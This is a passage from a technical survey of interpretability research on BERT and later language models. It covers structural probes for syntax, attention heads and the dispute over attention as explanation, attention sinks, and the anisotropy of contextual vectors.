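The chain links each word to the next and recovers nearly half of the tree, so BERT-large's 82.5 is less impressive than it would be if the starting point were zero. The random network passes ELMo's context-free vectors through an untrained layer the same size as ELMo's own, so ELMo's 17.2-point lead over it is due to training on text. The random network improved on the chain mostly by deviating from it in simple ways.

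Researchers use control tasks because a probe might learn the task by itself. This probe scored 26.8 on context-free vectors, so it evidently can't learn to parse from just any informative vectors.

Hewitt and Manning also limited how many dimensions the transformed vector could have. Accuracy stopped improving somewhere between 64 and 128 dimensions, compared with 768 in BERT-base's vectors and 1,024 in BERT-large's and ELMo's. The tree therefore takes up a small part of the space, which leaves room for other information such as word senses.

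### A parser of the same size

In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues questioned whether syntax needed a special probe. They kept the matrix *B* and the distance formula but trained the matrix as a conventional parser. The training loss is the difference in total length between the correct tree and the minimum spanning tree under the current distances, so it falls to zero when the trees match. The parser doesn't have to get the distance between "a" and "the" right, as long as linked words are nearer than the alternatives.

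On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recalculated the distances from each method's predicted tree, the gap in correlation nearly vanished, leaving an average difference of 0.0006 in the parser's favour. They tentatively recommended UUAS because it was better understood, and argued that anyone who proposes a new measure should show why it matters.

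Hewitt and Manning had anticipated part of this objection. When reviewers suggested probing directly for the word that each word depends on, Hewitt and Manning agreed that a more complex probe would almost certainly parse better, but replied that their probe tests "an extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge, in which the vectors encode the distance between every pair of words. On that reading, distance correlation is the more relevant measure and a better parser does not refute the hypothesis. However, many people cite the UUAS figures as a measure of how much syntax BERT encodes, and the parser shows that those figures are underestimates.

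A later variant changed the distance and kept the number of parameters. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with

2 − 2 exp( −‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² / 2σ² )

where σ sets the scale. This quantity rises quickly at first and levels off at 2, so training concentrates on words that are close together. UUAS improved in all six languages they tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic information non-linearly, and they noted that the formula resembles the one for attention weights.

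The conclusion about non-linear encoding does not readily follow. The new distance always increases when the old one does, and a minimum spanning tree depends only on the order of the distances, so the two formulas produce the same tree for any given matrix *B*. The improvement must come from training, which found a better matrix, much as it did for the parser. A linear transformation was therefore enough to capture the extra syntax.

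### Nonsense words

In ordinary text, the meanings of words help reveal the grammar. Anyone who sees "dog", "bites" and "man" in a list can guess which noun is the subject. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to remove this help with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They added regular endings to invented words that look like English, which gave 1,361 different forms. They then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an annotated test set with randomly chosen invented words of the same grammatical form. They kept the correct trees and words such as "the" and "of".

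They trained the structural probe and the parser on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and tested them on both normal and nonsense sentences. The parser's UUAS averaged 15.4 points lower on the nonsense sentences, though with BERT it still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, BERT's lead in distance correlation over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53 per cent, from 0.078 on normal sentences to 0.037 on nonsense. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77 per cent, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a left-to-right chain.

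The probes had clearly relied in part on word meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the problem may be the probes, which learned from sentences full of semantic cues. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense as well but didn't have enough invented words. BERT's tokeniser might also have caused part of the drop, because it splits unknown words into fragments that rarely occur together. The remaining 20-point lead is fairly good evidence that the vectors encode some syntax independently of word meaning.

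They added that undirected, unlabelled trees are a very simplified version of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels of a standard annotation scheme raises the number to over a billion.

### Nearby words

Probes also tend to link words that are near each other in the sentence. The Stanford blog post showed four sentences in which plural nouns came between a singular subject and its verb, but the probe still found the subject and verb close together in BERT-large. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 80,000 artificial sentences on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In sentences such as "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe often linked the verb to "cat", the noun next to it. BERT-large made this error less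 often than the two newer models, perhaps because it uses the words on both sides of each word.

The error was more common when both nouns agreed with the verb. The probe did better when only the subject did, as when "cats" replaces "cat" and only "mouse" agrees with "moves". Even without a second noun, putting three words between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Links deep in the tree were also harder to recover, but the predictability of the words made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues could not tell how much of this was due to the language models, because most links in the probe's training data join adjacent words, which would teach any probe to prefer such links. Overall, the probes still recovered far more links than a baseline based on distance in the sentence.

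Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored the probe separately on each of 42 grammatical relations. It was best at fixed phrases and passive auxiliaries, and worst at links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". For BERT-base, three quantities accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in scores between relations: the average distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances (both on a logarithmic scale), and the variety of words that can head the relation. Words with similar meanings counted as less varied. Relations with more varied heads were harder to recover. The pattern was similar in four other models, including ModernBERT and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

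Vigneaux and colleagues interpreted the effect of varied heads as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract notion of "subject" would apply equally well to any verb. Their explanation is tentative because the effect is a correlation across 42 relations in English, and they trained only one probe for each set of vectors.

The distances may also reflect structure that dependency trees leave out. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 models on sentences in which the subject and verb of an embedded clause were always the same number of links apart in the dependency tree. In every model, the probe's distance between the two words was shorter than in a baseline construction when the clause had a finite verb, and longer when it had an infinitive. Chomsky's minimalist programme, a rival theory of syntax, predicts such a difference. If this interpretation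 is right, some of the distances scored as errors against a dependency tree may contain information about grammar.

### Directions, labels and other languages

The structural probe's distances cannot distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", because both have the same undirected tree. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, extended the method to angles. Their Polar Probe learns one matrix under which distances should still match the tree. The difference between the vectors of two linked words should also point in the same direction for every link of the same type, such as subject or object, and in perpendicular directions for different types. If the difference points the opposite way, the roles of the two words are reversed.

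This probe got the link, direction and label all right for 70.2 per cent of words with BERT-large, compared with 62.9 per cent with Llama-2-7B and 60.6 per cent with Mistral-7B. On vectors from an untrained model, it distinguished the types of relation no better than chance. BERT's lead over models more than twenty times its size suggests that training to fill in hidden words, using context on both sides, makes trees particularly easy to extract.

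Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, applied the original probe to eleven languages in multilingual BERT, a single network trained on text in 104 languages. UUAS averaged 76.8, which was on average 22 points above the better baseline for each language. In English the score was 80.1, against 57.4 for the same network with its attention layers randomised. That randomised network is a closer comparison for BERT than the random ELMo layer in the original study.

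They then held out each of the eleven languages in turn, training a probe on the other ten and testing it on the one left out. The probes averaged 70.4, so the languages evidently share much of the geometry, though the score for Chinese was only 7 points above the baseline. Word order did not seem to explain the transfer, because probes trained on languages that put nearly all adjectives before the noun recovered French adjectives about equally well before and after the noun.

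Chi and colleagues also examined the differences between the vectors of linked words, as the Polar Probe later did, but without giving the probe any labels. The differences formed clusters that largely matched the standard grammatical relations, and the English and French clusters overlapped. They concluded that such models learn "certain linguistic universals", which is a strong claim to base on eleven languages that, as they acknowledged, do not represent the variety of human languages.

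### How trees emerge across the layers

Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, used the structural probe to find the order in which BERT's layers build a tree. As in the pipeline study of BERT-large, they gave each successive probe access to more layers. For each part of the tree, they then calculated the expected layer, which is the average layer at which the score improves. They distinguished the skeleton of the clause, meaning the main verb and its direct dependents, from the links inside phrases such as "a major stir".

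In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the links inside phrases emerged at lower layers than the skeleton, which suggests that the network builds trees from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the two developed roughly in parallel. The expected layer is an average, so it may not correspond to any particular place in the network, a weakness that Niu and colleagues identified in the pipeline studies. The result could also partly reflect distance in the sentence, because links inside a phrase tend to be short and Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at recovering long links.

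Someya and colleagues then tested whether the timing affects what BERT does. They gave it 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". When BERT-base preferred the wrong verb, the skeleton had tended to form unusually early, whereas in BERT-large it had tended to form unusually late. They proposed an optimal range of layers in between. But the comparison depends on only 16 errors by BERT-base and 17 by BERT-large, with opposite patterns. Networks with better trees don't seem to be better at grammar either, since *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probe accuracy did not predict performance on grammar tests across 32 models.

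## Attention patterns as evidence of linguistic knowledge

A probe has to be trained, so there is always some doubt about how much it learned itself. Attention weights seemed to avoid this problem, because the network computes them as it runs and researchers can read them directly. Suppose an attention head that is updating "bites" in "a dog bites the man" gives the five words the scores in the first row below. To turn these scores into weights, softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

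| | a | dog | bites | the | man |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *e* to the power of the score | 1.0 | 20.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Attention weight | 0.036 | 0.730 | 0.099 | 0.036 | 0.099 |

Here "dog" gets 73 per cent of the weight. If the same head gave most of its weight to the subject whenever it updated a verb, we would naturally conclude that it finds subjects. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) described attention as "naturally interpretable" for this reason and looked for such heads in BERT.

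### Heads that match grammatical relations

Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. For each of the 144 attention heads and each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction, and checked whether the treebank linked the two. Many grammatical relations hold between words a fixed distance apart. In "bites the man", for example, the verb is two places to the left of its object. They therefore compared the heads with a baseline that always picks the word at the fixed distance that works best for that relation.

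| Relation | Example | Best head | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" and "man" | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | "man" and "bites" | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive | "her" and "dog" | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | "near" and "cats" | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | "old" and "dog" | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun compound | "guard" and "dog" | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | "dog" and "bites" | 58.5 | 45.5 |
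| All relations together | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The attention heads for determiners and direct objects are impressive, given that nobody trained BERT on grammatical labels. For adjectives and noun compounds, the best head does little better than always picking the next word. No head is very accurate for the subject relation, which determines whether the verb should be "bites" or "bite".

Each figure is the best of 144 heads, so a high score could be due to luck. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* by repeating the experiment on BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and on a copy with random parameters. For direct objects, the best trained head scored 86.4, compared with 12.9 for the best random head and 40.5 for a fixed-distance baseline, so luck is not a plausible explanation. For adjectives, though, the trained network again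 had only a small lead over the baseline (84.0 against 78.7).

The fourth head of layer 5 also did well on coreference, which involves longer links. Given a mention such as "it" or "the company", Clark and colleagues checked whether the head put most weight on an earlier mention of the same thing. It did so 65 per cent of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was right 27 per cent of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52 per cent of the time. A simple rule-based system scored 69 per cent.

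### From single heads to whole trees

No head came close to parsing in general, as the last row of the table shows. Htut and colleagues tried to extract whole trees by treating a head's weights as link strengths and finding the tree with the greatest total. The results were only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though the method, unlike the chain, started from the correct root of each tree.

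The information might still be spread over many heads. To combine them, Clark and colleagues trained a small probe on the weights alone. If aₖ(i, j) is the weight that head *k* gives to word *j* when it updates word *i*, the probability that word *j* depends on word *i* is

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σₖ [ bₖ · aₖ(i, j) + cₖ · aₖ(j, i) ] )

where bₖ and cₖ are two learned numbers for each head. This probe found the right word for 61 per cent of words. A second version let the importance of each head depend on the two words involved, which it knew through their GloVe vectors, and scored 77. With "the" and "cat", for instance, it could rely on the determiner head. A small network that used GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, but no attention, scored 58, so attention contributed a good deal.

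Because Hewitt and Manning's structural probe had scored about 80, Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's vectors contain little more syntax than its attention weights. They acknowledged that the comparison is loose. The structural probe's score ignores the direction of links, and that probe used one layer, while the attention probe used all twelve. The attention probe also used GloVe vectors and was trained on annotated trees, so the doubts about trained probes apply to it too.

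### Removing heads

An attention head can match a grammatical relation without affecting what the network does. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked for heads that link a word to its semantic roles, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". In 473 short sentences, two of BERT-base's 144 heads stood out for making these links. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on tasks from the GLUE benchmark and found that disabling each of these two heads, by making its attention weights uniform, did not lower accuracy on any task.

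Kovaleva and colleagues also sorted the heads' attention maps into five recurring patterns. Some heads put their weight on the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of passages, some on the previous or next word, and some on a mixture of these. Others spread it over one of the two input sentences. Only the fifth group varied with the input in a way that might reflect grammar or meaning. Using a classifier trained on about 400 hand-labelled maps, they estimated that this group made up 32 to 61 per cent of heads, depending on the task, and stressed that this was an upper bound.

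Disabling a head sometimes improved results, by up to 1.2 percentage points, and disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on one task. The largest gains came on the two tasks with the least data. They were also the best of many attempts on the same validation examples, so they probably overstate the benefit.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads more systematically from a BERT-base fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most heads could go individually with little effect. In any single layer, keeping only the best of the twelve heads changed accuracy by less than one point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. To remove heads from the whole network, they multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, normally 1, and ranked the heads by how strongly the loss *L* responded to a small change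 in it:

importance of head *h* = average of | ∂L / ∂ξₕ |

They could remove about 40 per cent of the heads, starting with the least important, before accuracy dropped sharply.

How much this weakens attention maps as evidence of grammatical knowledge depends on which heads are dispensable. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied the 48 encoder heads of translation models and found that the important ones tended to have recognisable functions. Some pointed to the next or previous word, others followed a grammatical relation, and one in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. The researchers then gave every head a gate that could shut it off, and continued training with a penalty for open gates. On an English–Russian model, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points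 from about 30. The specialised heads were the last to be removed. When very few heads remained, some that had pointed to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well.

The two kinds of result are compatible. A model translating English into Russian has to identify the subject, because Russian marks it in word forms, whereas many GLUE examples may be solvable without semantic roles. Removing one head at a time also can't reveal a function that several heads share. Pruning therefore shows which heads a network can do without on a particular task. If removing a head has no effect, that is only weak evidence that its pattern was meaningless.

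### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many researchers had gone further and used attention to explain individual predictions. If a model rated a film review as negative and had put most weight on "waste", they would highlight "waste" as the reason. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights are a faithful explanation of how the model reached its output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much deleting the word changes the output. Different weights should also lead to a different prediction.

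Neither condition held reliably in their experiments, which used recurrent networks with a single attention step, an older and simpler design than BERT. The average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was below 0.5 on every data set, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one film review, they moved the weight from "waste" to "was" with almost no effect on the output. For many examples, they found very different attention weights that changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01. The exceptions included hospital notes that the model classified as describing diabetes. Those predictions seem to have depended on a few words, and shifting attention away from them did change the prediction.

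Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this procedure gave the experimenters too much freedom. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each example and left everything else fixed, so one trained model might not produce all those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on three of the six data sets they tried, networks with uniform weights did about as well as those with learned attention, so we learn little from shuffling the weights on those data sets.

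Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival models to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights could not differ as much as the earlier experiment had suggested. They then used each set of weights in a simple model that processes every word without its context. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905, uniform weights 0.863 and the rival's weights 0.700, so the original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter. On a second set of hospital notes, however, the rival's weights worked as well as the original's.

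They concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a faithful explanation or merely a plausible one. Plausibility may have little practical value, since Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, found in experiments with people that attention maps failed to increase trust in a model, even on tasks where the weights agreed with other measures of importance. For faithful explanations, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the use of attention over saliency methods, which are designed to estimate each input word's effect on the output.

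Clark and colleagues responded to the criticism by saying that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and that a head that tracks direct objects is a discovery even if some task doesn't use it. That is a fair defence of the accuracies they reported, but making it means giving up the claim that attention reveals what the network relies on. Researchers now mostly use interventions to study what a network relies on. BERT's attention weights are also hard to interpret because by layer 8 the vector for "dog" already contains information from the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on it need not mean that the word "dog" matters.

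### Large weights that carry little

The most striking pattern in BERT's attention, a focus on separator tokens, has nothing to do with grammar. A separator marks the end of each of the two input passages. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together received more than half of the attention, whereas an even spread across a typical input of 128 tokens would give them less than 2 per cent.

Clark and colleagues considered two explanations for the attention that heads give to the separator. The first was that the separator might collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use. Its own attention should then be spread widely, but over 90 per cent of it went to the two separators. They preferred the second explanation, that heads use the separator as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head must put them somewhere even when it finds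 nothing relevant. In the direct-object head, objects attend to the verb, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in the attention to separators also had very little effect on BERT's predictions.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed how a large weight can have so little effect. A head's output is a sum of terms α · f(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector it multiplies. What a word contributes therefore depends on the length of the whole term:

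contribution of x = ‖ α · f(x) ‖

If the separator has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 1, it contributes 0.8. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 8 contributes twice as much. When Kobayashi and colleagues measured BERT-base this way, on data from the earlier study, the separator's contribution was small. The larger the weight on it, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, the correlation was near zero (−0.06).

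Common words such as "the" also had shorter vectors than rare ones, so they contributed less even at equal weight. Attention weights alone can therefore be badly misleading about where a head's output comes from. Vector lengths correct that error, but they do not show whether later layers use the output.

### Attention sinks in later models

The same behaviour reappeared on a larger scale in models that generate text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the current term, "attention sink", for a token that attracts a large share of attention despite having little meaning. The study was about running models on very long texts while storing only the most recent tokens. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, predictions collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out of storage, and keeping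 just four of them restored performance.

In these models the sink is usually the first token, the only one that every later position can attend to. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that it received almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters). In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured attention from the last token of each prompt in six open models. Between 63.9 and 79.5 per cent went to the first token and the last token itself, leaving at most about 36 per cent for all the other words.

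Barbero and colleagues traced the idea that attention heads often do nothing back to the work on BERT. They found a head in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that closely parallels BERT's direct-object head. It puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the first token, which has the shortest value vector. They proposed that networks need to do nothing so often because attention averages vectors, and repeated averaging over many layers would make them all alike. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through Gemma if they had removed the special token at the start.

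Attention sinks can form without a fixed first position. Diffusion language models, which generate text by refining all of it over several steps, use context on both sides as BERT does. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their sinks move to different tokens between steps, but the sink is consistently the token with the shortest vector.

A rival interpretation remains, that the model uses the sink to store information for later. This resembles the explanation that Clark and colleagues rejected for BERT's separator. Researchers can test the no-op account by changing the design of attention, since a head that can switch off its output by other means should rely less on a sink. Some newer models have a gate that does this, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that such gates reduce sinks.

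## The geometry of contextual vectors and the problem of anisotropy

Researchers can also study an encoder's vectors without training a probe, simply by measuring the angles between them. If BERT treats "dog" and "cat" as similar, their vectors should point in similar directions, and the vector for "bank" should turn when the topic changes from money to rivers. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

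cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Cosines between word2vec or GloVe vectors agree fairly well with people's judgements of how similar two words are, but in BERT and its relatives even unrelated words tend to have a high cosine. This tendency of vectors to point in similar directions is called anisotropy, and the vectors are commonly described as lying in a narrow cone. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different contexts, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in layer 12, the last.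 BERT-base and ELMo were also more anisotropic in their upper layers, with a few exceptions.

### How much a word's vector changes with context

Ethayarajh asked whether the networks choose among a few fixed vectors for each word, one per sense, or produce a new vector for every context. The data contained many sentences that share a word, such as one about a dog running along a road and another about a dog with bacon on its back.

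Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, and it is 1 if context has no effect. Intra-sentence similarity is the average cosine between each word in a sentence and the mean of that sentence's vectors. It shows whether context simply draws all the words of a sentence together. Maximum explainable variance (MEV) is the share of the variation in a word's vectors that lies along a single direction:

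MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix that contains all the word's vectors, largest first. If MEV is 1, one static vector could replace them all.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If random words have a cosine of 0, a self-similarity of 0.95 suggests that context hardly changes a word's vector, but if random words have a cosine of 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore calculated each measure for random words in the same layer and subtracted the result.

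| | ELMo | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word in different sentences | Less similar in higher layers | Less similar in higher layers | Hardly more similar than random words in the last layer |
| Words in the same sentence | More similar in higher layers | Mostly less similar in higher layers, but more so than random words | About as similar as random words |
| MEV before correction | Below 5% | Below 5% | About 30% in layers 2 to 11 |

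After correction for anisotropy, maximum explainable variance (MEV) averaged less than 5 per cent in every layer of every model. The words with the lowest self-similarity included "the", "of" and "to", which have few senses but occur in many different contexts. Ethayarajh concluded that the networks do not assign each word one of a fixed number of sense vectors, and that a static vector would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

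The evidence from "the" and "of" supports the first conclusion well, but the MEV figures are less convincing support for the second. If a word's vectors have similar lengths and an average cosine of 0.6, the formula gives an MEV of at least about 0.6, yet the figure for GPT-2 was half that. The published numbers probably describe variation around a word's average vector, which is the obvious choice for a static replacement. Ethayarajh also built static vectors from the main direction of each word's contextual vectors. Those from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on seven of nine benchmarks, but those from the last layer did so on only three.

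### Word senses

A word's vectors can cluster by meaning and still vary continuously within a cluster. Coenen and colleagues collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted BERT-base's vectors for that word in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" formed three well-separated clusters, one for each of three meanings. Within one cluster, the sentences fell roughly in order of how many people died.

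Two-dimensional plots can exaggerate clusters, so they also tested how well the vectors identified word senses. For each sense of a word, they averaged BERT's vectors over labelled examples, then gave every new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. This method had an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most common sense and 70.1 for the same method with ELMo. It beat the best published system at the time, and accuracy rose steadily through the layers. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) reviews similar successes with nearest-neighbour methods. It also cites a version of BERT that improved on meaning-related tasks after extra training on broad sense categories, which suggests that the original had not captured senses perfectly.

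Coenen and colleagues then trained a linear transformation to bring occurrences with the same sense closer together. It reached 71.2 per cent accuracy with only 128 dimensions, so they suggested that word senses occupy a small part of the space, separate from syntax. But a random projection to 128 dimensions reached 69.6 per cent, so the evidence for such a region is modest.

In another experiment, they used "and" to join two sentences containing the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". In the last layer, the share of vectors that were closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.43 to 8.23 per cent. BERT's vector for a word evidently absorbs some meaning from irrelevant neighbouring text.

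### A few very large coordinates

High cosines between unrelated words need not mean that the words are alike in most respects. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (10, 1, 0) and the vector for "bites" is (10, 0, 1). Their cosine is

(10 × 10 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√101 × √101) = 100 / 101 ≈ 0.99

Without the first coordinate, the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. Subtracting a baseline from the cosines would not reveal this difference. If "dog" occurred again with the vector (10, 1, 0), its cosine with the first occurrence would be 1, only 0.01 more than the cosine between "dog" and "bites", and subtracting the same baseline from both would leave that gap unchanged.

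Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that real networks behave much like this example. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each of four networks, including XLNet, a successor to BERT.

| Network and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension | Share from the three largest |
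|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Each of these networks has 768 dimensions. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the five that contributed most to the average cosine, that average was no higher than 0.25 in any layer of any network. They called these dominant dimensions "rogue dimensions". A rogue dimension raises cosines overall, and because its value also varies a great deal between words, it changes their order too. In layer 11 of BERT, cosines calculated without the largest contributor explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the original cosines, so most judgements about which words are "similar" depended on a single dimension. The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input.

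A simple remedy is to standardise the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean over a large sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every dimension has the same spread. Timkey and van Schijndel compared the results with human ratings of word similarity. Standardisation improved the match in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT, and the top layers then did about as well as the middle ones or better. The top layers therefore apparently keep the information about word meaning that earlier studies had suggested they lose. After five dimensions were removed, a word's vectors in different contexts were also clearly more alike than the vectors of random words, even in the last layer of GPT-2. The rogue dimensions therefore account for a good deal of Ethayarajh's most dramatic results.

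In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found that these dimensions matter to the model's performance. They looked for dimensions with unusual parameters in layer normalisation, the step at the end of each layer that rescales a vector's entries. BERT-base had two, numbers 308 and 381. Disabling both throughout the network changes just 48 parameters out of 110 million, but it raised the loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In models already fine-tuned on GLUE tasks, disabling the two unusual dimensions lowered scores by between 8.6 and 44.1 points. When the researchers disabled them before fine-tuning, scores fell by at most 2.9 points, so the network can learn to do without them.

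Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, found that setting a rogue dimension to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet had almost no effect on the predictions. But they changed one layer at a time, while Kovaleva and colleagues changed all of them, and the mismatch between size and importance was smaller in BERT. A dimension can also matter without carrying much information about the word. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that normalisation divides the vector by a scale calculated from all its entries. One huge entry largely determines that scale, so changing it rescales every other entry. The study found such dimensions in every transformer it examined, including GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3-14B, and cites evidence linking them to attention heads that do nothing, like those behind attention sinks.

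### Where the shared direction comes from

The best-known explanation of anisotropy concerns rare words. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, studied the vectors that a model uses to predict words. The model compares its last hidden vector *h* with a learned vector *w* for every word in the vocabulary:

p(word l | h) = exp(h · wₗ) / Σₖ exp(h · wₖ)

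When the correct word is *y*, a training step with learning rate η makes two kinds of change:

correct word: w_y ← w_y + η (1 − p(y | h)) h

any other word: wₗ ← wₗ − η p(l | h) h

Each training step moves the correct word's vector towards *h* and all the others away from it. A rare word is hardly ever the correct one, so nearly every step pushes it away from some *h*. If the hidden vectors all lie roughly on one side of the origin, these pushes add up in one direction. Rare words receive nearly the same pushes, so they end up close together. Most of the vocabulary is rare words, so most word vectors end up in the narrow cone.

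Gao and colleagues proved that the output vector of a word that never occurs in training will grow without limit in a direction that has a negative dot product with every hidden vector, if one exists. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin. They argued that layer normalisation makes this very likely. Many models also use the output word vectors as input to the first layer, a practice known as weight tying, so the cone these vectors form affects the network from the start.

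Later work supports parts of this account. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that tied vectors are shaped mainly by their role in prediction, because the gradients from prediction dominate early in training. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, attribute the problem partly to the optimiser. Adam, the standard method for adjusting parameters, scales up the updates to rare words. A version that applies the same scaling to every word produced better word vectors.

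Rare words cannot be the whole explanation, though. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found that models that read and predict characters or bytes, and so have no long list of rare words, were at least as anisotropic as ordinary ones. In the speech models they tested, the average cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. All but two of the image transformers were anisotropic too. Most convolutional networks, an older design without attention, were close to isotropic.

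They suspected that attention itself was responsible. When they added the same vector to every input of an untrained BERT layer, the queries and keys grew longer and attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer words. They then followed a BERT model through training. In almost every head, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. They proposed that training rewards sharp attention and that the vectors drift in a common direction as a result.

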